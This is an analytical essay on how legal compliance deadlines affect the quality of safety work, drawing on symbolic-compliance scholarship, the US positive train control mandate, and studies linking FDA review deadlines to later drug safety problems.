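# Regulatory Deadlines and the Quality of AI Safety Tooling

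## The question, and how a compliance date creates a market

Laws on safety, finance and personal data usually set a date by which firms must comply. As the date approaches, firms buy the software, audits, legal advice and written policies they lack. Some of these purchases make an accident or a data leak less likely. Others only document that the firm met its duty, which is usually cheaper and is enough under many laws. The question is which kind of purchase a law with a deadline tends to produce, and why. This is hard to answer because a deadline always comes with a particular rule, inspectors and fines, and often with auditors paid by the firms they audit, and any of these could explain a good or bad result.

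### Terms

A **compliance date** is the day from which a legal duty applies and an authority can punish breaches of it. It often falls years after the law passes. A **compliance artefact** is a document, such as a report, notice or certificate, that a firm produces to show that it met a duty. **Substantive engineering** is a change to a product or process that lowers the chance or size of harm, whether or not anyone documents it. The two often go together. For example, a factory that replaces a leaking valve will also log the repair. Artefacts are also useful in themselves, because a safety plan is hard to check if nobody has written it down. **Symbolic compliance** means producing the artefact without changing the underlying practice.

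A **performance rule** requires a measurable result, such as a train that stops itself. A **process rule** requires a procedure, such as a risk assessment, but doesn't specify the result. Under a process rule, the artefact may be the only thing an inspector sees, so most of the argument about symbolic compliance concerns rules of that type. A **third-party audit** is a check by an outside firm. The audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A **backcheck** is an independent repeat measurement that tests whether an auditor reported truthfully.

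Some further terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its duties take effect in steps until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A **high-risk AI system** is one used for a purpose that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or as a safety component of a regulated product. A **general-purpose AI model** is a model that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products. **Conformity assessment** is the procedure by which a provider shows before sale, alone or through an outside body, that a product meets the legal requirements. A **harmonised standard** is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

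### From a date to a market

Suppose a legislature passes a law today and sets the compliance date two years ahead. A firm that starts at once takes the risk that the regulator will change its guidance or that the necessary software will get cheaper, and nobody can fine it for waiting. Many firms therefore wait, and because they share a deadline, they then buy in the same few months.

A vendor whose product works better over ten years then has little advantage over one who can install something by the end of the quarter. Auditors and specialist engineers take years to train, so their number cannot grow quickly to meet a rush of orders. Instead, their prices go up, each job gets less of their time, or less experienced people take the work. The buyer will struggle to notice a weak product, because it has probably never bought one of this kind before and weak and strong products come with the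 same kind of certificate. An accident or a thorough inspection would show the difference, but the buyer may never have either.

This argument rests on incentives and will not hold everywhere. A manufacturer with a five-year design cycle, for instance, cannot wait until the last quarter. But there is some numerical evidence for the part about vendors. ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, an essay by the law professor Ari Waldman, describes the trade that grew up around the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In 2017 the International Association of Privacy Professionals profiled 51 vendors of privacy technology. Its next report had 192, an increase of about 276 percent (the essay gives it as nearly 400 percent). Buying from such vendors was the second most popular compliance strategy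 in 2017, the last full year before the law took effect.

Waldman also found that almost 72 percent of the vendors had at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most of the products covered at most two or three of the law's many requirements. One company with 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, advertised technology that "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation." The directory may have grown because its compilers searched harder, and the figures include no comparison with a privacy law that had a later compliance date or none. The figures are consistent with the date having created a market, but a strict law with large fines might have drawn in the same vendors more slowly without that date.

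Sellers can also frighten buyers into spending more, even though the buyers still can't tell which measures work. The sociologist Frank Dobbin writes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018) that American executives understood little of what complying with employment law involved, and that personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated the legal risk to get them to buy "all sorts of compliance measures."

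### When the artefact is cheaper

A simple decision rule shows how a firm might choose. It is an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. Let *e* be the cost of the substantive engineering, paperwork included, and *a* the cost of the artefact alone. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector looks past the document and finds the gap, *F* the penalty if that happens, and *b* whatever the firm itself gains from the engineering, such as fewer breakdowns. Doing the engineering costs the firm *e* − *b* on balance. Producing only the artefact costs *a* plus the expected penalty, *pF*. A firm that counts nothing but money therefore does the real engineering when *e* − *b* < *a* + *pF*, which rearranges to

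*e* − *a* < *pF* + *b*

A hypothetical firm gets no private benefit from the work (*b* = 0). The engineering would cost 400,000 euros and the artefact 40,000 euros, and the firm faces a possible penalty of 5 million euros.

| Situation | Extra cost of engineering (*e* − *a*) | Expected penalty (*pF*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find the gap 2% of the time | €360,000 | €100,000 | Artefact alone |
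| Inspectors find the gap 10% of the time | €360,000 | €500,000 | Engineering |
| Same 10%, but haste raises *e* to €600,000 | €560,000 | €500,000 | Artefact alone |

The firm stops choosing paperwork at a detection rate of 7.2 percent if it has time, and at 11.2 percent if it is in a hurry. Only the last row isolates the effect of the date, because the law, the fine and the inspectors are the same as in the row above. In that row, the firm goes back to paperwork only because it is rushed.

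Cheaper paperwork has only a small effect on the turning point. If a vendor's template cuts *a* from 40,000 to 5,000 euros, the turning point moves from 7.2 to 7.9 percent. The effect would be larger if the template also made the document so convincing that inspectors stopped looking further, because that would lower *p*. A compliance date might also lower *p* by sending every firm's documents to the regulator in the same month.

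The rule leaves a lot out. It assumes that a firm with no document is certain to be in trouble, that a firm does either all of the engineering or none of it, and that the firm knows *p*, although nobody knows *p* in the first year of a new law.

### Why some scholars expect paperwork

The best-developed theory of symbolic compliance comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, and its main case is workplace discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in general terms and gave employers no list of steps to take. Edelman argued in *Working law* (2016) that such a broad and ambiguous law leaves it largely to managers to decide what compliance means from day to day. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, but the offices often had no real authority over hiring or promotion.

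Edelman's more original claim is that as the same structures spread from firm to firm, judges began to treat them as signs of good faith. Dobbin traces how this happened with the grievance procedure for harassment. Defence lawyers kept bringing it up. Judges first mentioned it in occasional decisions and later called it relevant, and in two 1998 rulings the Supreme Court accepted it as part of a defence. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the meaning of the law is shaped inside the organisations it regulates.

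Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested how this affects people who sue. They took a representative sample of federal discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the Act and identified those in which the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a policy or office without asking whether it worked. Employers were much more likely to win those cases. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. The link may not be entirely causal, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the policy to justify that result.

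If Edelman is right, the decision rule needs correcting because *p* is not fixed. As more firms produce an artefact, courts and inspectors accept it more readily, and the next firm has less reason to do anything else. A regime that began with thorough inspections could become box-ticking even if the law stayed the same.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), raised a similar worry about auditing. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argued that the demands politicians and the public make on audits do not match what audits can do, and that audits have side effects on the organisations that undergo them. According to LSE's summary of his research, organisations adopted quantitative performance measures to become "auditable", and the measures then shaped how they worked. Software may take this further. His later essay, *Auditability in the digital age*,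 describes a risk that auditing becomes one more app attached to the audited firm's own systems, so that the evidence is no longer independent of the firm.

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy, drawing on product demonstrations and interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendor executives. Waldman found that where privacy law is vague, compliance staff have wide latitude to frame it as a matter of limiting the company's legal risk. Making the law clearer does not necessarily help, because the clear parts are mostly process rules, and software can generate the paper trail for a process without anyone handling data differently. Interviews and demonstrations are good evidence of what vendors build and how staff understand their duties, but weaker evidence of how much data companies would have collected without the law. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's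 *Ari Waldman Interview* takes his critique seriously but thinks many privacy laws and company programmes are generally a good thing.

### When rules change practice

The more hopeful scholars do not deny any of this. They are interested in the conditions under which it fails to happen.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines when a government should use a process rule. If the government can easily measure the result it cares about, it can use a performance rule. If the firms in an industry are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the equipment. Process rules suit the remaining cases, where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one prescription. Food processing is the paper's main example. An inspector cannot see or smell most microbes, and no single method suits every plant, so US rules require each plant to identify its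 own hazards, set limits at critical points, monitor them and keep records.

Process rules are most useful where results are hardest to observe, but that is also where inspectors will find it hardest to tell a working plan from one written only for show.

Their formal model is close to the decision rule above, except that the firm decides twice. It first chooses whether to plan, which costs *C*p, and then learns *M*, its net payoff from carrying out the plan. The regulator can set one expected penalty, *P*1, for having no plan and another, *P*2, for ignoring one. The firm then carries out its plan if *M* + *P*2 is above zero. In the earlier notation, *P*2 is *pF* and *M* is *b* − (*e* − *a*), so this is the same inequality.

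Sometimes a penalty for not planning is enough by itself, because the useful change would pay for itself and the firm has never looked for it only because looking seemed too expensive. Massachusetts built its toxics law on this idea. Firms must write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals, but they don't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. That is encouraging, though "at least some" is a low bar and the facilities were reporting on themselves.

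When the change would lose the firm money, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common situation, the regulator must enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Firms then have a reason not to look very hard for safety measures. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a saving of 1 million dollars, and a 10 percent chance that it will reveal a safety measure which the regulator will force it to adopt for 2 million. The expected loss is 100,000 dollars, before the cost of the planning itself. If the law requires a plan anyway, the firm can treat it as "a paper exercise". The regulator can make this harder through earlier involvement, protection for whistleblowers, independent measurement of some of the data, and expertise among its inspectors. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its authority,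 but a congressional watchdog found that they typically lacked the training to evaluate the plants' plans for controlling microbes.

A performance rule can also require more than existing products achieve, which lawyers call technology-forcing. The argument for such a rule is that firms cannot substitute paperwork for a testable result due by a fixed date, so somebody has to invent a product that achieves it. The danger is that nobody does so in time, and the regulator must then either punish a whole industry or move the date.

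Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan put more weight on people inside the firm. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. According to Waldman (2018), Bamberger and Mulligan found that officers with real power inside a company took it further than the written law required. But the officers they interviewed were the ones most likely to have such power, and Waldman's own research among engineers found that the products reflected a much narrower idea of privacy.

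A firm may also come to see the work as useful to itself, which raises *b*. Dobbin's *Strength of a Weak State* reports that employers kept opening offices for complying with employment law even after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, because managers had come to justify the offices as good for loyalty and productivity. This shows that a practice can outlive the threat that started it, but the practice here was opening offices, which Edelman would count as a symbol.

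The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Krieger and colleagues, who are on the sceptical side, report research in which agreements with goals and timetables that someone would hold the employer to increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often a law creates that kind of accountability.

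### What counts as evidence

Studies of compliance measure different things, and some of these are stronger evidence than others. The weakest evidence is that the artefact exists, such as a chemical plant's pollution plan on file. Better evidence is that the artefact is accurate, which a backcheck can establish by confirming that the plant releases what it reports. Next comes evidence that practice changed, for example that the plant switched to a less toxic solvent. The strongest evidence is that harm fell, because fewer people breathed in the chemical or became ill.

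Each step can fail separately. A summary of *From Compliance to Progress*, an academic paper on corruption, distinguishes policy-practice decoupling, where a firm does not follow its policy, from means-end decoupling, where the firm follows its policy but does not get the intended result. More audits can fix policy-practice decoupling but not means-end decoupling, which they may make worse if they tie the firm to a procedure that does not work.

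The accuracy of reported figures deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that reported pollution may rise or fall when regulators watch more closely, depending on whether they can verify the reports. A rise might mean only that plants had become more honest in their reporting.

Pollution that falls after a law takes effect might have fallen anyway, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in different states. During the 1990s, 14 US states required plants to plan for the control of toxic chemicals. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and found that those under the rules reduced their toxic releases more than the rest and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. She also checked whether they had merely begun to report fewer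 chemicals. This is some of the best evidence that a process rule can change practice, and it contradicts the blanket prediction that such rules produce only paperwork. It does not show that they always work, and Coglianese, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, warned that such strategies will not always change much.

Comparing states with and without a rule measures the combined effect of the rule and its date. To separate the two, a researcher needs the same rule with different dates, which some laws provide by accident. When a law staggers its dates, firms whose deadline has passed can be compared with firms still waiting under the same text. If the waiting firms have already done the work, the date mattered little. If firms do the work in the last few weeks and it is worse than what early starters did, haste is the likely cause. Size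 thresholds allow another comparison. If a duty begins at 50 employees, firms with 49 and 51 should otherwise be much alike, unless some of them stopped hiring to stay below the threshold. Comparing them measures the effect of the whole duty if small firms are exempt, and something close to the effect of the date alone if small firms only get longer to comply.

Extensions are the most direct test of a deadline's effect because they change the date but not the rule. If firms stop work when an extension is announced, they were working to meet the date. If they continue and the product improves, the original date was too early. But legislators seldom postpone a law that is going well. The EU postponed the dates for high-risk AI systems in 2026 partly because the technical standards were late, and firms without standards to follow might have done poor work whatever the deadline.

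## Positive train control on US railways

US railways are one of the clearer cases of a legal deadline leading to working safety equipment, although Congress had to move the deadline. Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when its crew fails to. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* defines it as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Congress let the railways choose the technology, so the law is close to a pure performance rule.

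### How the equipment stops a train

A computer on the locomotive first works out where the train is. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Commuter Rail* (2024), one of the three main American systems uses satellite positioning and the other two use equipment fixed to the track. The computer then looks up that position in a database of the line's curves, speed limits, signals and switches. Railways had to survey their routes to build these databases, and the freight railway BNSF alone had about 22,000 miles to map.

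The database doesn't include recent changes, so the train receives current information by radio. Trackside devices report what the signals show and which way the switches are set. A central office sends temporary speed limits, the locations of work crews and the section of track the train may occupy. The computer uses this information to calculate where braking must begin. It warns the engineer (the driver) and applies the brakes if the engineer does not slow down.

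Near DuPont, Washington, the speed limit falls from 79 to 30 miles per hour at a curve. A train that slows steadily from speed *v*1 to *v*2 at a rate *a* travels a distance of (*v*1² − *v*2²) / 2*a*. If the brakes slow it by an assumed 0.5 metres per second every second, it must start braking about 1,070 metres (two-thirds of a mile) before the curve. For a red signal, a wrongly set switch or a train ahead, the target speed is zero. Real systems must also allow for the train's weight, the gradient and the state of the track, and a heavy freight train can need several miles to stop. In December 2017 an Amtrak passenger train reached the curve at about 78 miles per hour, on a line where PTC was not yet working, and derailed onto a motorway.

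### From Chatsworth to completion

When Congress acted, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, had been asking for automatic train control since a collision in 1969. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) describes radio-based systems that the industry began developing in 1983. The systems worked, except on lines without signals, but the industry did not think a national network would pay for itself. In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, published standards for railways that chose to install PTC. A decade later only a few routes had it in service.

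On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train whose engineer had been texting passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring 102. Both houses of Congress already had bills on positive train control. The House bill set a deadline of 2014, and the Senate bill set a narrower requirement with a deadline of 2018. Five weeks after the collision the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law with a deadline of 31 December 2015, which looks more like a compromise between the two bills than an engineer's estimate. Congress also dropped a House provision that would have let the regulator grant extensions.

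The Act at first covered roughly 70,000 miles of track, including main lines with regular passenger service and busy freight lines that carried gases poisonous to inhale. The industry's trade association sued over the tests for exempting a line, and the regulator then agreed to exempt lines that would no longer carry passengers or such gases by the end of 2015. This removed about 10,000 miles.

The first deadline failed to get the railways ready in time. In August 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) reported that railways had submitted only three of 38 required safety plans. BNSF had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives, while Union Pacific had not finished any of its 6,532. The railways had some good reasons for the delay. Several could not buy the radio frequencies they needed, only four major suppliers had proven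 equipment, and Congress had given commuter lines little money. But BNSF and Union Pacific faced much the same law and had the same suppliers, and the regulator noted that railways' efforts had varied widely. BNSF also had a head start from testing an earlier system of its own.

GAO's *Positive Train Control* found in September 2015 that 20 of the 29 railways it examined expected to miss the deadline by one to five years. The large freight railways had warned Congress of "crippling disruptions" if it kept the deadline, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. In October Congress gave every railway until the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for those that met certain conditions.

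The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) published the mileage for the ends of 2016 and 2018. The later figures in the table come from the regulator's announcements.

| Date | Route miles with PTC | Share of required miles |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 10,163 | 18% |
| End of 2018 | 45,933 | 79% |
| End of 2019 | 55,601 | 96% |
| 30 September 2020 | All but about 223 | Over 99% |
| 29 December 2020 | 57,536 | 100% |

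The 2019 and September 2020 figures include lines still in advanced field testing. Commuter railways were also further behind than the 2019 figure suggests. In its update for that quarter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported PTC on only 54.7 percent of their required miles. Trains also had to work with the equipment of every railway whose track they used, and just 38 percent of the 229 pairings of track owner and visiting railway met this requirement. Nine months later, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported that only 223 miles remained to be activated. The last of these were operating at least two days before the final deadline, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that it had certified every system.

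### Why the later dates worked

The original law already specified a testable function, required federal certification and provided for fines. The regulator could charge $16,000 per violation per day, or $25,000 if the violation was wilful, so one violation lasting a year could cost $5.84 million even at the lower rate. A railway could not hide a main line that lacked PTC, so the chance of detection in the previous section's decision rule was close to one. But nearly all the railways were late together, and punishing them all might have stopped much of the country's freight, so the fines had little effect even though detection was almost certain.

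The 2015 amendment made it possible to single out railways that were behind schedule. To get time beyond 2018, a railway had to show that it had installed all its hardware, acquired all its radio frequencies and trained its staff. The largest freight railways and Amtrak also needed PTC running, at least in trials with ordinary trains, on most of the territory or route miles they had to equip. Other railways had to start such trials on at least one stretch or meet substitute criteria set by the regulator. The regulator had to give any railway that met these conditions a new deadline, no more than 24 months later. It could also fine a railway for missing the yearly installation totals in the railway's own plan, so a railway could be in breach well before the final deadline.

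Each railway had to file a progress report every year, and the government had to publish it within 60 days. The regulator also named the railways most likely to miss the deadline. In early 2020 it named eight, including New Jersey Transit and Chicago's Metra. The railways reported their own figures, but a false figure would have been hard to sustain because a system needed federal certification before full use. Regulators had attended design reviews and field tests, so the check did not depend on an auditor hired by the railway.

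According to the Eno Center for Transportation (2019), only four railways, including Metrolink, said they had finished by the end of 2018, while 33 asked for more time. GAO later reported that almost all the railways had received two-year extensions. By then most of the equipment was in place and the remaining work was largely testing, so the extensions were not necessarily a second failure.

The milestones were not the only reason mileage jumped after 2016. The Department of Transportation pointed out that the railways had achieved more in two years than in the previous eight, but a mile counts only when the trackside devices, radios, locomotives and software all work together, so most of the miles were always likely to come late. Federal grants and loans of about 3.4 billion dollars also helped. The voluntary standards of 2005 had produced little, which is stronger evidence that the mandate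 mattered. It is harder to tell how much of the later progress came from the milestones and how much from equipment that had finally matured.

The deadline may also have made the technology worse. The Congressional Research Service describes a more advanced system in which a central computer follows every train in real time. It could increase capacity and save fuel as well as prevent accidents. No US railway subject to the mandate was installing it in 2018, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadlines. Most laid PTC over their existing signals instead. At a 2013 forum, a former official of the regulator called some of its allowances for the deadline "shortcuts".

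The exhaust limits in the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act are the best-known American comparison. Congress required cuts of 90 percent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later, although no carmaker had a production car that could achieve them. Government tests measured exhaust emissions directly. These deadlines were also postponed. The Environmental Protection Agency first refused a one-year extension, then granted it with weaker interim limits after a court sent the decision back. Congress later delayed the full standards further and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. The interim limits were still strict enough that manufacturers put catalytic converters on most 1975 cars, and oil companies had to supply unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalyst.

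### What the delay cost

NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2018) told Congress in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 Act. Those accidents killed 29 people, injured more than 500 and caused over $190 million in damage. These figures, often used to show the harm done by delay, overstate the harm done by missing the original 2015 deadline. The Philadelphia derailment, which killed eight people, happened in May 2015, seven months before that deadline. Only two of the fatal accidents Sumwalt described individually came after it: DuPont, where three people died, and Cayce, South Carolina, where a collision in February 2018 killed two.

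NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) reported the board's finding that working PTC would have prevented the DuPont derailment. The local transit agency had identified the curve as a danger and was installing PTC, but service began before PTC was ready and without any other safeguard. The board recommended that regulators ban passenger trains from new or upgraded routes until PTC works there. The law allowed the line to open without PTC because the general deadline fell later, but it did not require the line to open that month.

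The installation work contributed to the danger at Cayce. The track owner had switched off the signals for work that included preparing for PTC, and a crew left a switch set towards a siding where a freight train stood. The same thing had led to a collision in Wyoming in 2016. The NTSB urged that, during such work, the first train after a switch change should approach slowly, a simple precaution that did not require PTC.

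### Safety since 2020, and whether it was worth the money

By January 2021 the NTSB (2021) had investigated 154 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. There is less evidence about what has happened since. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that train accidents per million train-miles have fallen 31 percent since 2005 and says PTC has helped reduce the most catastrophic kinds. The overall rate cannot show this, because the Congressional Research Service expected PTC to prevent less than 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 collisions and derailments a year, most of which happen in rail yards. Main-line collisions had already fallen by 91 percent between 1975 and 2018, according to Trains' *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (2021). It would be more useful to count the four targeted kinds of accident on equipped lines and compare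 the total with the roughly two a year that Sumwalt reported.

There are good engineering reasons to expect PTC to reduce such accidents, as long as the equipment is on and its data are right. Investigators of a 2013 derailment in Spain that killed 79 people found that staff had turned off a faulty train control system. After a 2005 derailment in Japan, an audit found that the automatic system's speed settings were too high on many curves. US law now requires railways to report how often PTC fails to start, which reveals some of these problems. PTC also has gaps in what it covers. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control*, the NTSB wants railways to add the location of the rear of each train so that the system can prevent more collisions.

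The cost objection is serious. In 2009 the regulator expected the equipment to cost more than 10 billion dollars, later raised to about 14 billion, plus 850 million a year to maintain. It put the safety benefits at 90 million a year, so maintenance alone would cost over nine times as much as the accidents prevented. Sumwalt's figures give a similar result. Even at 20 million dollars per death, 29 deaths in ten years come to 58 million a year, and property damage adds 19 million, for a total of 77 million excluding injuries. About 95 percent of rail deaths in the decade to February 2016 were of trespassers or people at level crossings, whom PTC was not required to protect.

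The regulator replied that PTC could eventually bring business benefits of 4 billion dollars a year, but these depended on a more advanced system than the one the railways installed. A better reply is that an average of past accidents may miss the worst ones. In 2005 a train ran through a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, and leaked chlorine that killed nine people and drove 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. A similar leak in a large city could be far worse. Still, the benefits would have to be many times the regulator's estimate to match the cost. The cost is mainly an argument against the rule rather than its deadline, since a later date would have left most of the cost in place. But more time might have allowed some railways to choose a system that recovered part of its cost.

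## Review deadlines at the US Food and Drug Administration

The most direct measurements of how deadlines affect safety work come from drug review, where the deadline applies to the regulator, not the firm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and since 1992 it has had to make most of these decisions within a set number of months. Each application has its own deadline, so researchers can compare drugs the FDA approved just before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times.

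### The review clock

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and its critics complained mainly that it was slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The review period starts when the company submits its application. It lasts six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat conditions that have no satisfactory therapy. For other drugs it was 12 months at first, and Congress cut it to 10 in 1997.

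The FDA had to act on 90 percent of applications by the deadline or face funding cuts, according to the Harvard Gazette. Tens of millions of dollars in fees were at stake, and by 2008 fees paid for about half of the agency's spending on new drug reviews. A review that runs one day over counts as late, just like one that runs six months over, so staff have a strong reason to finish in the last few weeks and much less reason to hurry afterwards. But the deadline only requires an answer, so the FDA can meet it by sending the application back to the company.

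### Approvals pile up

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 new drug approvals by the FDA between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the hazard of approval for each month of review, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it has not already done so. By their estimates, the hazard for priority drugs under the new law was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. Drugs from before the law show no such peak.

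The 1997 change is the best evidence that the deadline itself caused the bunching. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the estimated hazard ratio for the tenth month rose from 0.4 to 7.8, while the ratio for the twelfth month fell from 11.7 to 3.8. Extra money or staff would not explain why the peak moved to the new deadline, though they might have made reviews faster. The fall after the deadline was less sharp under the 10-month limit and was not statistically significant.

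### Safety problems after approval

The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs that companies had submitted between 1993 and 2006. They counted an approval as near-deadline if it came in the deadline month or the month before. They treated safety withdrawals, safety alerts and new black-box warnings (prominent label warnings of a serious risk) as signs of a poor decision. These outcomes are closer to evidence of harm than those used in most compliance studies, although they measure the FDA's later corrections rather than injuries to patients.

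Drugs approved near their review deadlines had 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning. They also had more safety alerts. The estimates were adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, and the company's record of past approvals.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the number of cases in which the event happened divided by the number in which it did not. In data the FDA released on 314 drugs from much the same period, five near-deadline drugs left the market for safety reasons and 83 did not, so the odds were 5/83, or about 0.060. For all other drugs they were 6/220, or about 0.027, which gives an odds ratio of 2.2. If one of the five near-deadline withdrawals had fallen outside the two-month window, the ratio would have been 1.5.

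The figure of 6.92 is very uncertain because there were so few withdrawals. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. The figure is also much higher than the raw 2.2, so most of its size must come from the statistical adjustments or from differences between the two sets of data. The model sorted 337 drugs into 137 disease groups, which is many groups for a dataset with perhaps a dozen withdrawals. The estimate for black-box warnings is based on more cases and has an interval from about 1.2 to 8.7.

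### The dispute over the numbers

The argument had begun four years earlier, when Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008) gave the paper's estimates of excess risk as 5.5 for withdrawals and 4.4 for black-box warnings. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, said the agency had tried to confirm the numbers and could not. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues explained the objection in a letter to the journal.

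Carpenter replied with corrected figures, the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had missed many as well. The original paper had found serious safety problems in 14 percent of near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of others. The correction narrowed the gap, with new figures of 15 and 5 percent.

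| Outcome and source | Near-deadline approvals (88 drugs) | Other approvals (226 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawals, FDA | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New black-box warnings, FDA | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either event, counting each drug on the FDA's list once | 13 (15%) | 23 (10%) |
| Either event, Carpenter's corrected figures | 15% | 5% |

The FDA calculated that chance alone would produce a gap in withdrawals as large as the one observed about 19 percent of the time, and a gap in warnings as large as the one observed about 40 percent of the time. The FDA and Carpenter found the same rate of problems among near-deadline drugs, but they disagreed about the comparison group, in which the FDA counted roughly a dozen more drugs with a withdrawal or warning.

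The comparison group is awkward. Four of its six withdrawn drugs had gone through two or three rounds of review, so the comparison is partly with drugs that the FDA had initially declined to approve. Eight of its 19 black-box warnings were for psychiatric drugs, which have an unusually high rate of safety problems, so a study that doesn't adjust for the disease each drug treats could understate the effect of the deadline.

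FDA staff also challenged the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli), objecting that it contained data errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant." Some of the same officials later examined more than 200 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Of these drugs, 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received later black-box warnings. Closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome, according to *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017). With only 11 withdrawals, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

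*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and other researchers outside the agency, followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The rate of later safety events was 1.9 times as high for near-deadline approvals as for other approvals, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, according to Brennan's *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017), so the study supports the finding about warnings and alerts much more than the one about withdrawals.

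Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, which suggests that speed itself is not the problem. (Short reviews and near-deadline approvals overlap, because a priority drug approved on its deadline has also had a short review.) Near-deadline drugs might instead have more problems because the FDA approves easy drugs early and takes until the deadline on hard ones, even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, and by comparing near-deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before the law. Both checks supported their result, but neither can rule out unrecorded differences between the drugs.

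Comparing all drugs from before and after 1992 is less useful, because the law brought in money and staff along with the deadlines. One such analysis of 748 drugs, described by BioPharma Dive, found that withdrawals and black-box warnings rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant change in black-box warnings.

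### What gets cut short

If near-deadline reviews are worse, the most likely reason is that the last steps get too little time. At the end of a review, the FDA usually settles the label, which includes the warnings and lists the patients who should not take the drug. In 2003 the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff, some of whom worried that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and debate applications. The report described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process." A new black-box warning is a correction to the label, so the findings on warnings fit this explanation well.

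Carpenter and colleagues have some indirect evidence for it. Drugs under the deadline law were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee, where outside experts discuss a drug's risks in public. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than others to go before one, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. The researchers did not test whether missing or hurried discussions led to the later safety problems.

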